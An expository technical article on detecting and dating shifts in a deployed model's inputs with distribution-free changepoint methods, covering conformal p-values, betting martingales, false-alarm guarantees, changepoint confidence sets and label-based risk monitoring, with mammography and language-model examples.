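# Detecting and dating a shift in a deployed model's inputs: changepoint methods with valid confidence sets under exchangeability

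## The monitoring problem and the statistics it needs

Changepoint analysis is the branch of statistics that studies ordered data whose distribution changes partway through. Its two tasks are detection, which means deciding whether a change has occurred, and localisation, which means estimating when it occurred. The field grew out of industrial quality control, where an inspector checks whether a machine has started making bad parts. Deployed machine-learning models raise the same problem. A model is reliable only while its inputs resemble the data its developers used to build and test it, and the inputs can change without anyone noticing.

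In breast screening, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women in the UK. The system recalled (flagged for further tests) 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model. Those were different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a before-and-after comparison, in which a commercial system's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. Recalibrating the system's decision threshold lowered the rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. A similar problem could arise when a hospital replaces a scanner or when a language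 model's users begin to ask different questions. Both examples come from *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026).

A model's errors are the natural thing to monitor, but measuring them often means waiting for the correct answers. Kelly and colleagues, for example, used a 39-month follow-up to establish which women had cancer. The images, and any number computed from them, are available the same day. Five radiology societies therefore suggest, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that a hospital could record the characteristics of its inputs when it accepts a model and watch for drift from that baseline.

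When Kelly and colleagues ran their system live at two London screening services, with a threshold based on data from 2016, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The gap was wide enough to notice within about two weeks, and the team reset the threshold. But the women attending varied a good deal from week to week, so someone watching by eye could easily miss a smaller shift.

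An operator wants to know whether the model's inputs have changed and, if so, when. The date determines which mammograms someone should read again and which images are recent enough to use for recalibration. Both answers will sometimes be wrong, so the operator also needs to know how often.

### A stream with a single change

Write X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on for the input stream, in order of arrival. Usually each X is a score, a single number computed from the input by a fixed rule. One common score is the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The single-change model has two distributions, P₀ and P₁, and one unknown position at which the stream passes from one to the other:

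X₁, …, X_ξ come from P₀, and X_ξ₊₁, X_ξ₊₂, … come from P₁.

Here the changepoint ξ is the index of the last observation before the change. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) uses this convention for stored records, and Liu and colleagues use it for live streams but call the changepoint t₀. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) instead uses T, the index of the first observation after the change. If a clinic takes 400 images on its old scanner and every later one on its new scanner, then ξ = 400 and T = 401. A stream that never changes has T = ∞.

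The model makes the simplifying assumption that there is one abrupt change, after which the new distribution persists. It does not fit gradual changes, such as a lens slowly clouding over, or temporary ones, such as a fault that someone repairs after a week. A monitor that works on the score also cannot detect a change in the inputs that leaves the score's distribution the same.

Nobody can write down the distribution of mammograms, or of the questions people ask a language model, so the methods of interest are distribution-free, meaning they assume nothing about the form of P₀ or P₁. They do assume that the observations within each segment are exchangeable.

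### Exchangeable and i.i.d. data

Random variables are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all have the same distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. They are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Formally, (X₁, …, Xₙ) has the same distribution as (X_σ(1), …, X_σ(n)) for every permutation σ of the positions (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d.

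Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and we draw without replacement. The sequence red, red, blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5, and blue, red, red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. Reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a red ball on the first draw lowers the chance of red on the second from 3/5 to 1/2.

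Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and someone draws one coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that exchangeability of two tosses requires only that heads-then-tails be as probable as tails-then-heads. Here both have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the first toss is strong evidence about which kind of coin was drawn. Each toss on its own is heads with probability 0.5, but after one head the probability of another is 0.82.

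De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. As in the coin example, a distribution is drawn at random, and the observations are then drawn independently from it. The theorem does not apply to the urn example because drawing without replacement from a finite urn produces a finite sequence.

For infinite sequences, exchangeability is hardly a weaker assumption than i.i.d. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows that a test of one assumption is then also a test of the other at the same significance level. For a record of fixed length, exchangeability can be much weaker. Suppose seven observations are the numbers 1 to 7 in some order. A random shuffle of those numbers is exchangeable and always produces such a record. Under any i.i.d. distribution, the probability of such a record is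 at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6%. An analyst who had chosen this event in advance could therefore reject the i.i.d. assumption at the 1% level but would have no evidence against exchangeability.

A guarantee that needs only exchangeability therefore covers more situations than one that assumes i.i.d. data, but a method that offers it cannot use some of the evidence that an i.i.d. analysis could. Exchangeability still rules out trends, weekly cycles and runs of similar images from the same patient, because in all of these the order carries information.

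A change partway through the stream means that the stream as a whole is no longer exchangeable. If the new scanner raises the scores, for example, high scores are concentrated towards the end. The observations within each segment, before and after the change, remain exchangeable. Hore and Ramdas also assume that the two segments are independent, an assumption Saha and Ramdas do not need. Distribution-free methods can therefore detect a change by testing whether the whole stream is exchangeable, and locate it by finding where to split the stream so that each segment is exchangeable.

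### P-values from ranks

A p-value measures how surprising the data are under a null hypothesis, here the hypothesis that nothing has changed. By definition, if the null hypothesis holds, the p-value is at or below any level τ with probability at most τ. For example, if nothing has changed, the probability of a p-value of 0.03 or less is at most 3%.

Exchangeability yields such a number without any knowledge of the distribution. Suppose someone reveals the n scores seen so far but not their order. Under exchangeability every order is equally likely, so the newest score is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, or any other. The conformal p-value turns this rank into a fraction:

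p = (number of scores, the newest included, that are at least as large as the newest) / n.

If the twentieth image has a higher entropy than all nineteen before it, only its own score is at least that high, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If three of the earlier images had matched or exceeded it, p would be 4/20 = 0.20. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this p-value is valid for exchangeable scores with any distribution, but with twenty scores it can never be below 0.05.

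*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) makes the p-value more useful for monitoring by breaking ties at random. The numerator becomes the number of strictly larger scores plus θ times the number of equal scores, where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and the newest score counts as equal to itself. In the example of the record-high image, p then falls somewhere between 0 and 0.05 instead of exactly at 0.05. When nothing has changed in the inputs, the p-values are exactly uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of one another, even though each new score is compared with the same old ones. They are independent because the rank of the twentieth score depends only on which of the twenty values came last, while the earlier ranks depend only on how the other nineteen are ordered.

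A monitor computes a p-value for every image, and a single small one is weak evidence of a shift. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever p was 0.05 or below, the chance of at least one false alarm within the first hundred images would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. It therefore needs a way to combine evidence across images that accounts for testing after every input.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

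A test martingale tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each p-value before it appears. A bet is a nonnegative function f whose average over a uniform p-value is 1. When the p-value p arrives, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by f(p). Before a change, the p-values are uniform, so no choice of bets makes the wealth grow on average. After a change, the wealth grows if the gambler has guessed the direction of the p-values' departure from uniformity. Conformal test martingales apply this scheme to conformal p-values.

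The function f(p) = 1.5 − p is a bet that p-values will be low because new scores are high. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine p-values of 0.05 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 1.45⁹, or about 28. The steeper bet f(p) = 2 − 2p reaches about 25 after five such p-values, but a single p-value of 0.9 cuts the wealth by four fifths. Both bets are fair, so the choice affects only how soon the wealth grows after a change.

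By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 0.05, and a threshold of 100 keeps it at or below 0.01.

Suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the average final wealth cannot exceed the initial 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were greater than 1/20, those successes alone would raise the average above 20 × 1/20 = 1. The chance is therefore at most 1/20. This argument does not depend on how often anyone checks the wealth, so an operator may check it after every image and act at once. The inequality also holds when the bets are slightly unfavourable to the gambler, so it can be used with methods that must allow for estimation error.

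### Two ways to limit false alarms

The alarm time τ is a stopping time, meaning that whether the monitor has raised an alarm by now depends only on the data up to now. Two standards for false alarms are in use, and they have very different consequences for a team whose monitor runs for years.

The stricter one bounds the false-alarm probability, the chance that an alarm ever occurs on a stream that never changes. Raising the alarm when wealth reaches 20 keeps this probability at or below 5%. A hospital with such a monitor has at least a 95% chance of never seeing a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Across twenty such hospitals, the expected number that ever see one is at most one. The bound applies to a single run, so a team that restarts its monitor after each alarm takes on a new risk of up to 5% every time.

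The weaker standard sets a lower bound on the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical detector, adds a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every input and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches a threshold c. With no change, the combined wealth after n inputs averages n, and Vovk derives from this that the expected time to reach c is at least c. CUSUM, another classical detector, uses only the wealth of the most successful gambler, so it is slower to raise an alarm at the same threshold and has the same guarantee. If the procedure restarts after each alarm, false alarms make up at most a fraction 1/c of all inputs in the long run.

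Suppose a service processes a thousand images a day and sets c at 100,000. Its average run length is then at least a hundred days, so we would expect up to about eleven false alarms in three years. The average also gives little information about the risk of an early false alarm. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate of one per hundred days, the chance of at least one is 10% in the first ten days and 63% in the first hundred, and it approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

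Some monitors bound only the average run length because bounding the false-alarm probability lengthens the detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Under a bounded average run length, the worst-case delay of the classical detectors does not depend on when the change comes. Under a bounded false-alarm probability, an alarm must require more evidence the longer the monitor runs. Liu and colleagues prove that if this probability is at most α, then for every large t some change between positions t and 2t has an expected delay of order at least ln(t/α)/KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution departs from the old. This holds even if the detector's designer knows both distributions exactly. The bound grows slowly, though. With α = 0.05, ln(t/α) is 9.9 at a thousand inputs and 16.8 at a million, so a thousandfold longer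 period before the change raises the bound by about 70%.

A modest extra delay in detection is worth accepting when an alarm takes a model out of clinical use and the monitor will probably never raise a false one. If an alarm only prompts a ten-minute look at some recent images, faster detection justifies eleven false alarms in three years.

The choice also affects what can be inferred about the date of the change. Saha and Ramdas report that with only a bounded average run length, no confidence set computed after the alarm can have guaranteed coverage over all runs. If a false alarm is certain to occur eventually, it will almost always precede a sufficiently late change, and the data collected by then contain no information about when that change will happen. The coverage guarantee must then be conditional on the alarm following the change. With a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, a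 conditional guarantee of 95% implies an unconditional one of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

### What a confidence set for the changepoint means

A single best guess at the date gives no idea of its own error. A confidence set is a set of candidate changepoints, computed from the data, whose chance of including the true one has a known lower limit. For a stored record of n observations, Hore and Ramdas define a distribution-free confidence set C at level 1 − α by the requirement

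P(ξ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

for every changepoint ξ from 1 to n − 1 and every pair of distinct distributions that satisfies their exchangeability assumption. The probability on the left is the coverage.

One way to construct such a set is to test every candidate position t separately. The null hypothesis for each t is that the change came right after observation t, and C keeps every t whose p-value exceeds α. A record of a thousand images requires 999 tests, but they need no correction for multiple testing, because C excludes the true changepoint only if the test at that position rejects, which happens with probability at most α.

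Suppose the method returns the positions 388 to 409 for such a record. Coverage of 95% means that if many clinics, each with one change somewhere in its record, applied the same method, at least 95% of their sets would contain the true changepoint. It does not mean that this particular change has a 95% probability of lying between 388 and 409. The true position is fixed but unknown, and assigning it a probability would require a prior distribution over the possible dates, which these methods don't use. Coverage also doesn't imply that positions in the middle of the set are more likely than those at its edges. The set is compatible with a new scanner as the cause if the maintenance log shows it was installed after image 391, but counts against that explanation if it was installed after image 350, since the method excludes the true position at most 5% of the time.

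Coverage also assumes that a change occurred. If the whole record is exchangeable, a test that relies only on exchangeability on either side of t keeps each position with probability at least 95%, so on average the set contains nearly the whole record. A set that wide suggests that the data do not locate any change, and it does not prove that one occurred.

At the same confidence level, better methods produce narrower confidence sets. Coverage alone does not measure usefulness, since a procedure that ignored the data could return every position 95% of the time and none otherwise, and its coverage would be exactly 95%.

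### What earlier methods assumed

Most of the older theory gets its precision by assuming knowledge that the operator of a deployed model lacks. The standard forms of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts use the ratio of the new distribution's likelihood to the old one's, so they need both distributions in advance. With that knowledge, as Vovk notes, each is optimal under certain criteria, but no one claims this for their distribution-free versions. For stored records, Hore and Ramdas list methods that assume a parametric model, such as a shift in the mean of Gaussian data, methods whose confidence statements hold only as the sample size goes to infinity, and methods that return only a point estimate. According to Saha and Ramdas, the procedures from the 2000s for computing a confidence set after a live alarm worked only after CUSUM, with both distributions known, and their coverage was exact only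 in the limit of a very late change and a very long average run length. Hore and Ramdas credit a 2026 paper by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with the first fully distribution-free confidence set for a changepoint.

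## Choosing what to monitor: inputs, scores or errors

A label is the correct answer for an input, such as a biopsy result for a mammogram. Labels often come late or stay incomplete, so practitioners rely on measures of input drift instead. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance. An alarm from an input monitor is evidence that the inputs have changed, but the operator must still check whether the model's answers have become worse.

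### Input shift and performance loss

Inputs can change without doing any harm. For example, an assistant that answers a shop's customers might get 4% of delivery questions and 4% of billing questions wrong. If billing questions grow from a fifth of the traffic to three fifths, a good input monitor will raise an alarm, but the error rate will still be 4%. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts sepsis risk from age. If the hospital begins to admit more young adults, nobody needs to intervene, because young adults are well represented in the training data and their risk is low and easy to predict.

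Performance can also fall while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same answer, which is now wrong. A new microbial strain that is especially severe in children would have a similar effect on the sepsis model, because the risk at a given age would change even if the patients' ages did not. A monitor that uses only the inputs cannot detect such a change, whatever score it uses.

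In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. In a concept shift, that relation changes. In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

A shift that is harmless for one problem can be harmful for another. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example in which two classes of points form round clouds on a plane and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The clouds lie far apart, so the error of the best classifier for the old mix rises only from about 2% to about 3%. If the centres of the clouds were half as far apart, the same change of mix would raise the error from about 14% to about 22%. An input monitor could raise an alarm in either case, and the operator could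 not tell from the alarm alone which case it was.

### Shifts in what people ask language models

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that members of the public sent to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from a model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts. Across 192 settings, the model with the mismatched data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which is not the same as a 73% fall in accuracy. In one case, a model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on month 7 against a model trained on months 0 to 7. It lost 53% of the comparisons and tied 15%.

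The measured shift in prompts and the loss rate both grew with time. This is stronger support for input monitoring than the weak correlations reported elsewhere, but it comes from small models fine-tuned on a narrow slice of traffic, for which a mismatch probably matters most.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) documents a more abrupt change in a larger version of the same collection, WildChat-4.8M. After September 2024, many more conversations began with the same long text, as if a program were filling in a template. Templates, defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations, account for 39% of the collection, and the ten most common account for over 15%. One of them is an instruction to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An input monitor should easily detect a change of this size, but would reveal little about whether the answers got worse.

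Prompts are also just one part of a language-model product. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts that can drift: the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback loop and the refusal policy. If someone loads outdated documents into the retrieval system, the answers can get worse while the prompts stay the same.

Some operators can't read the prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for an office product with hundreds of millions of users, where privacy rules keep the raw text inside the production environment. A language model in that environment classifies each interaction by properties such as intent, formality and desired output format. These classifications and simpler properties such as query length make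 up 21 descriptors, and only the descriptors leave the environment. The system compares their distribution in live traffic with their distribution in the developers' evaluation set.

For each descriptor, it computes the distance d between the two distributions and the average distance d̄ after randomly reassigning the evaluation set's probabilities among the categories. The alignment score is 1 − d/d̄, or zero if that is negative. A distance of 0.1 against a random average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.8, which is good by the standard of Levit and colleagues, who use that label for scores of two thirds or more. Experts then weight the descriptors, because a drift in what users want matters more than a drift in how formally they write. The score measures the size of a mismatch but has no false-alarm probability, and the random reassignment is not a test of exchangeability.

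### Reducing an input to one number

The rank-based p-values used for monitoring need a single numerical score for each input. Any such score discards most of the information in the input, so the choice of score determines which changes the monitor can detect.

The easiest scores to obtain come from the deployed model itself, such as a classifier's entropy or its confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. A two-class model that outputs 90% and 10% has the same entropy whichever class gets the 90%, so if the model is equally sure about cats and dogs, a monitor on entropy will miss a change from mostly cats to mostly dogs. That may be harmless, but it is more serious if the monitor misses an unfamiliar kind of input that the model misclassifies with its usual confidence.

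A density model fitted to the old data estimates how likely an input is, and that likelihood can serve as a score. Strange inputs should have a low likelihood, but some have an unusually high one. Consider an input made up of 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The likelihood is highest when every measurement equals its mean of zero, but such an input practically never occurs, because the squares of the measurements usually add up to about 100. A broken sensor that outputs the mean for every measurement would therefore get the highest possible likelihood. A monitor that bets only on low likelihoods would miss this fault, but it could detect it by betting on high ones too.

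The score can also come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image so that similar inputs get similar lists. It can be the distance from a new embedding to the centre of the old ones, or to its nearest neighbours among them. Prinster and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour score for their input monitor. Distance to the centre doesn't depend on direction, so inputs can move to the opposite side of the centre without changing it. Distance to the nearest neighbours can miss a change in the proportions of familiar inputs, since every new input still has close neighbours. Neither score can detect a change in something the embedding leaves out. For example, an embedding that captures the topic of a text may hardly change with its tone.

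Some embedding measures do not score individual inputs. MAUVE, for example, compares two samples of prompts, and Seegmiller and Preum use it with a thousand prompts in each. Lower values mean a larger shift, and MAUVE averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different regions. These values are useful for describing how far apart two periods are, but a monitor that ranks inputs one at a time needs a score for each input.

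The last common option is a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. It estimates the probability that an input is new, and can combine many weak signs of change into that one number. An ideal classifier of this kind orders inputs by how much more probable they are under the new distribution than under the old, and this ordering also helps narrow the confidence set for the date of the change. But before a change there are no new inputs to train on, so the classifier needs substitutes. A hospital could use test images from a scanner it is about to install, or blur some old images to imitate a dirty lens. The classifier may then miss changes that nobody thought to include.

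An operator can run several monitors, each on its own score, but each needs a higher alarm threshold to keep the combined false-alarm probability low. Five conformal test martingales, each with a threshold of 100, have a combined false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however strongly the scores depend on one another.

### Why the scoring rule must stay fixed

Liu and colleagues require a fixed function to compute the score, because applying the same function to exchangeable inputs produces exchangeable scores. The p-values then have the right distribution however poor the function is. A poor function therefore causes no extra false alarms, though it does slow detection.

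This fails when the rule depends on some of the inputs more than on others. Suppose a hospital fits a density model to 1,000 reference images and then ranks each new image against those same 1,000. The model tends to give higher likelihoods to the images it was fitted to than to fresh images from the same scanner. The fresh images therefore look unusual, their p-values are too small, and the monitor raises an alarm although nothing has changed. The hospital can avoid this by fitting the model on one part of the reference data and using only the other part for ranking.

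A scoring rule may learn from the data it scores if it treats all the observations in the comparison alike, so that shuffling them would leave each one's score the same. This requires refitting the model repeatedly. The test is not valid if an operator tries ten scores on the incoming data, picks the one that shows the largest change, and tests it as though it were the only one tried.

If the score is the deployed model's entropy, retraining the model can change the scores even when the inputs haven't changed. The monitor should therefore keep using a frozen copy of the old model or start again with a new reference sample. The same applies to the language model that assigns descriptors in a system like Microsoft's.

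### Testing whether the error rate has risen

With labels, an operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this for any bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss. Write R₀ for the risk on the old data, Rᵢ for the risk on the i-th production input and ε for the rise that the operator is willing to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that

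(R₁ + … + R_t)/t ≤ R₀ + ε for every t,

so the average risk since monitoring began never exceeds the old risk by more than ε. The observations must be independent, but their distribution may drift in any way at all. This is a different null hypothesis from exchangeability, since it allows the inputs to change as long as the average loss stays within the tolerance.

The test compares an upper confidence bound on R₀, computed from a labelled sample of old data, with a lower confidence bound on the average risk, computed from the production losses. The lower bound remains valid however often someone checks it. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 old data points, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error. If that error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points,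 the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the new error exceeds 17.5%. In return, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the operator chooses.

They tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions applied, only shifting the digits within the image did consistent harm, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. They also tested an image classifier that returns a set of candidate labels, using images with three strengths of added fog. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the rate at which the set missed the correct label by more than the 5 points allowed. An input monitor with enough data would probably have raised an alarm for most of these changes.

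Averaging since the start delays detection when the change comes late. Suppose the error is 5% for 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 25%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average passes 10% only after another 3,333 inputs, and the confidence bound takes longer still. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every input and raising an alarm when any of the tests rejects. This gives the weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats harmful shifts as a changepoint problem from the outset, and its expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

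*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead of the average. The null hypothesis is that at every step the expected loss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most a fixed limit ε. The test requires a bounded loss and a label after every decision, but it doesn't assume independence or any particular form of shift. It is again a betting game. A loss z multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, a wrong answer (z = 1) multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a right one (z = 0) by 0.8. If exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If fewer are wrong, the average factor is below 1 and the game is unfavourable to the gambler.

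In one experiment, a detector of unfamiliar images was monitored while the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The betting test took an average of 563 steps to raise an alarm after the true risk passed the limit. Comparing the observed average loss with the limit took 408 steps, but exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate of 10% for 4% of the detector settings. When both methods used only the last 50 observations, the delays fell to 349 and 77 steps respectively, but the simple comparison then had too many false alarms for 71% of the settings. The betting test stayed within the permitted rate for every setting in both cases. However, its guarantee applies to each setting separately and no longer holds if an operator switches between settings based on the results.

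None of these tests can detect a shift until the labels arrive. In breast screening, waiting for complete labels would delay an alarm by more than three years.

### When labels are scarce or missing

When few true labels are available, a second model can help estimate the error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep Podkopaev and Ramdas's null hypothesis but use another model to guess the labels for most inputs. They use the few true labels to correct the error rate that the guesses imply. Suppose the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% on a large batch. On a small sample with true labels, the guesses imply 10% and the true labels 15%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. It is unbiased however bad the guesses are, and good guesses make it more precise. But the labelled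 inputs must be a fair sample of the traffic, which customer complaints are not.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answers multiple-choice and similar questions, with one true label and 15 guessed ones at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average risk passed its limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for the version that used only the true labels. With better guesses from GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. These gains are modest. The runs also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, far more than most hospitals would accept.

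Monitoring errors without any new labels requires an assumption about those errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on old labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on a given input. They then choose one threshold for a high true error and another for a high predicted error. In production, the monitor flags every input with a high predicted error and tracks the flagged share. The null hypothesis is that the average share of inputs with a high true error never exceeds its old level by more than a tolerance.

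The false-alarm guarantee holds if inputs flagged despite a low true error are, on average over time, no more common than in the old data. Suppose the second model has learned to treat long questions as difficult. If customers begin to send long but easy questions, the share of flagged inputs rises but the true error does not, and the assumption fails. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

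The second model need not predict errors very well, since it only has to separate high errors from low ones. In tests on four tabular datasets with more than 7,000 artificial shifts, it explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors. The monitor still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, meaning those where the same test with true labels would have raised an alarm, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. On US census data, with models trained in one state in 2014 and tested on other states and years, the monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts with about 2% false alarms, while tracking the average predicted error detected 1%.

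This monitor still depends only on the inputs once it is running. It can separate some harmless input shifts from harmful ones, but it cannot detect the shop's new return policy, because the same questions produce the same predicted errors.

### Adapting to mild shifts

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, allows for a change in the inputs and tests whether anything else has changed. It starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale on a score such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the correct answer. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and when its wealth passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting the old data to resemble the new.

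Suppose the share of young patients rises from 30% to 60%. Each young patient in the old data then gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each older patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The p-value of a new score becomes the weighted share of scores at least as large, with ties broken at random as before. In practice nobody knows the two distributions, so the weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

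The null hypothesis is that the relation between input and label has not changed and that the estimated weights are correct. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false. Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too extreme for reweighting if the input martingale has also grown, and a concept shift if it has not. The concept-shift diagnosis is weaker, because the input martingale can also stay low when the inputs have shifted in a way its score does not detect.

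The betting argument requires successive p-values to be independent. The first versions of the paper left out a condition for this independence: given the values seen so far, the next observation must not depend on the order in which they came. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition, which holds automatically under the null hypothesis they use in practice, so the omission does not affect their experiments.

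On medical-expenditure data with a harmless input shift after the 500th observation, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. When images were brightened, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at mild and moderate levels but did at the most severe level. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, it detected concept shifts on three datasets with average delays of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

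That comparison somewhat favors WATCH because the two tests have different null hypotheses. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has to establish that the error has risen, while WATCH only has to establish that the scores no longer fit the reweighted old data, which could also happen if the model improved. Under the weaker guarantee, with an average run length of 20,000, the gap nearly disappears on two of the three datasets (102 observations against 111, and 156 against 154). The weighting mainly helps by reducing unnecessary alarms, since the ordinary martingale detected concept shifts just as fast. Both need the correct label for every new observation, and only the second martingale, which monitors the inputs, works without labels.

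### Matching the monitor to the question

When labels are slow to arrive, an input monitor and a test of the errors work well together. The input monitor gives early warning, and the estimated date of the change helps the operator choose which inputs to label first. By labelling a random sample of the traffic from before and after that date, the team can check for harm without waiting for the remaining labels. Regular label sampling is still necessary when there is no alarm, because a concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged.

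| Question | Quantity to monitor | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | Entropy, likelihood, embedding distance or the output of an old-versus-new classifier | None for the new inputs |
| Does the traffic still resemble the evaluation set? | Distribution of descriptors (Levit and colleagues) | No correct answers; a model assigns the descriptors |
| Has the average error since the start risen past a tolerance? | Average loss (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Old data and production inputs; labels may arrive late |
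| The same, with few labels? | Average loss from guessed labels, corrected with true ones (Zhang and colleagues) | Old data and a small, representative sample at each step |
| Is the expected error above a fixed limit now? | Loss after each decision (Timans and colleagues) | Every monitored decision |
| Have high errors become more common, with no new labels? | Share of inputs with a high predicted error (Amoukou and colleagues) | Old data only, plus an assumption about wrongly flagged inputs |
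| Has anything changed beyond a mild input shift? | Weighted ranks of prediction errors (Prinster and colleagues) | Old data and every new observation |

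## Raising an alarm by ranking each input among all earlier ones

Once an operator fixes a score, the simplest distribution-free monitor ranks each new score among all scores so far and bets that the ranks will stop looking random. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced this monitor, the conformal test martingale, in 2003 as a test of exchangeability. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) credits Ho (2005) with the first attempt to find changepoints with it.

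### From score to wealth

The monitor handles the n-th input in four steps:

1. It computes the input's score with the fixed rule.
2. It computes the p-value pₙ = (number of scores below the newest + θ × number of scores equal to it) / n, where θ is the random tie-breaker introduced earlier and the counts include the newest score.
3. It looks up the payoff of a bet that the gambler chose before seeing pₙ. A common choice is 1 + λ(pₙ − 0.5), with λ between −1 and 1.
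4. It multiplies the gambler's wealth by that payoff, and raises an alarm if the wealth has reached the threshold.

This p-value is based on ranking scores from lowest to highest, so an unusually high score has a p-value near 1 instead of near 0. A positive λ is a bet on high scores, a negative λ is a bet on low ones, and λ = 0 is no bet.

Here are the first four images of a stream, with λ = 1 throughout:

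| Entropy | Earlier scores below it | θ | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.28 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

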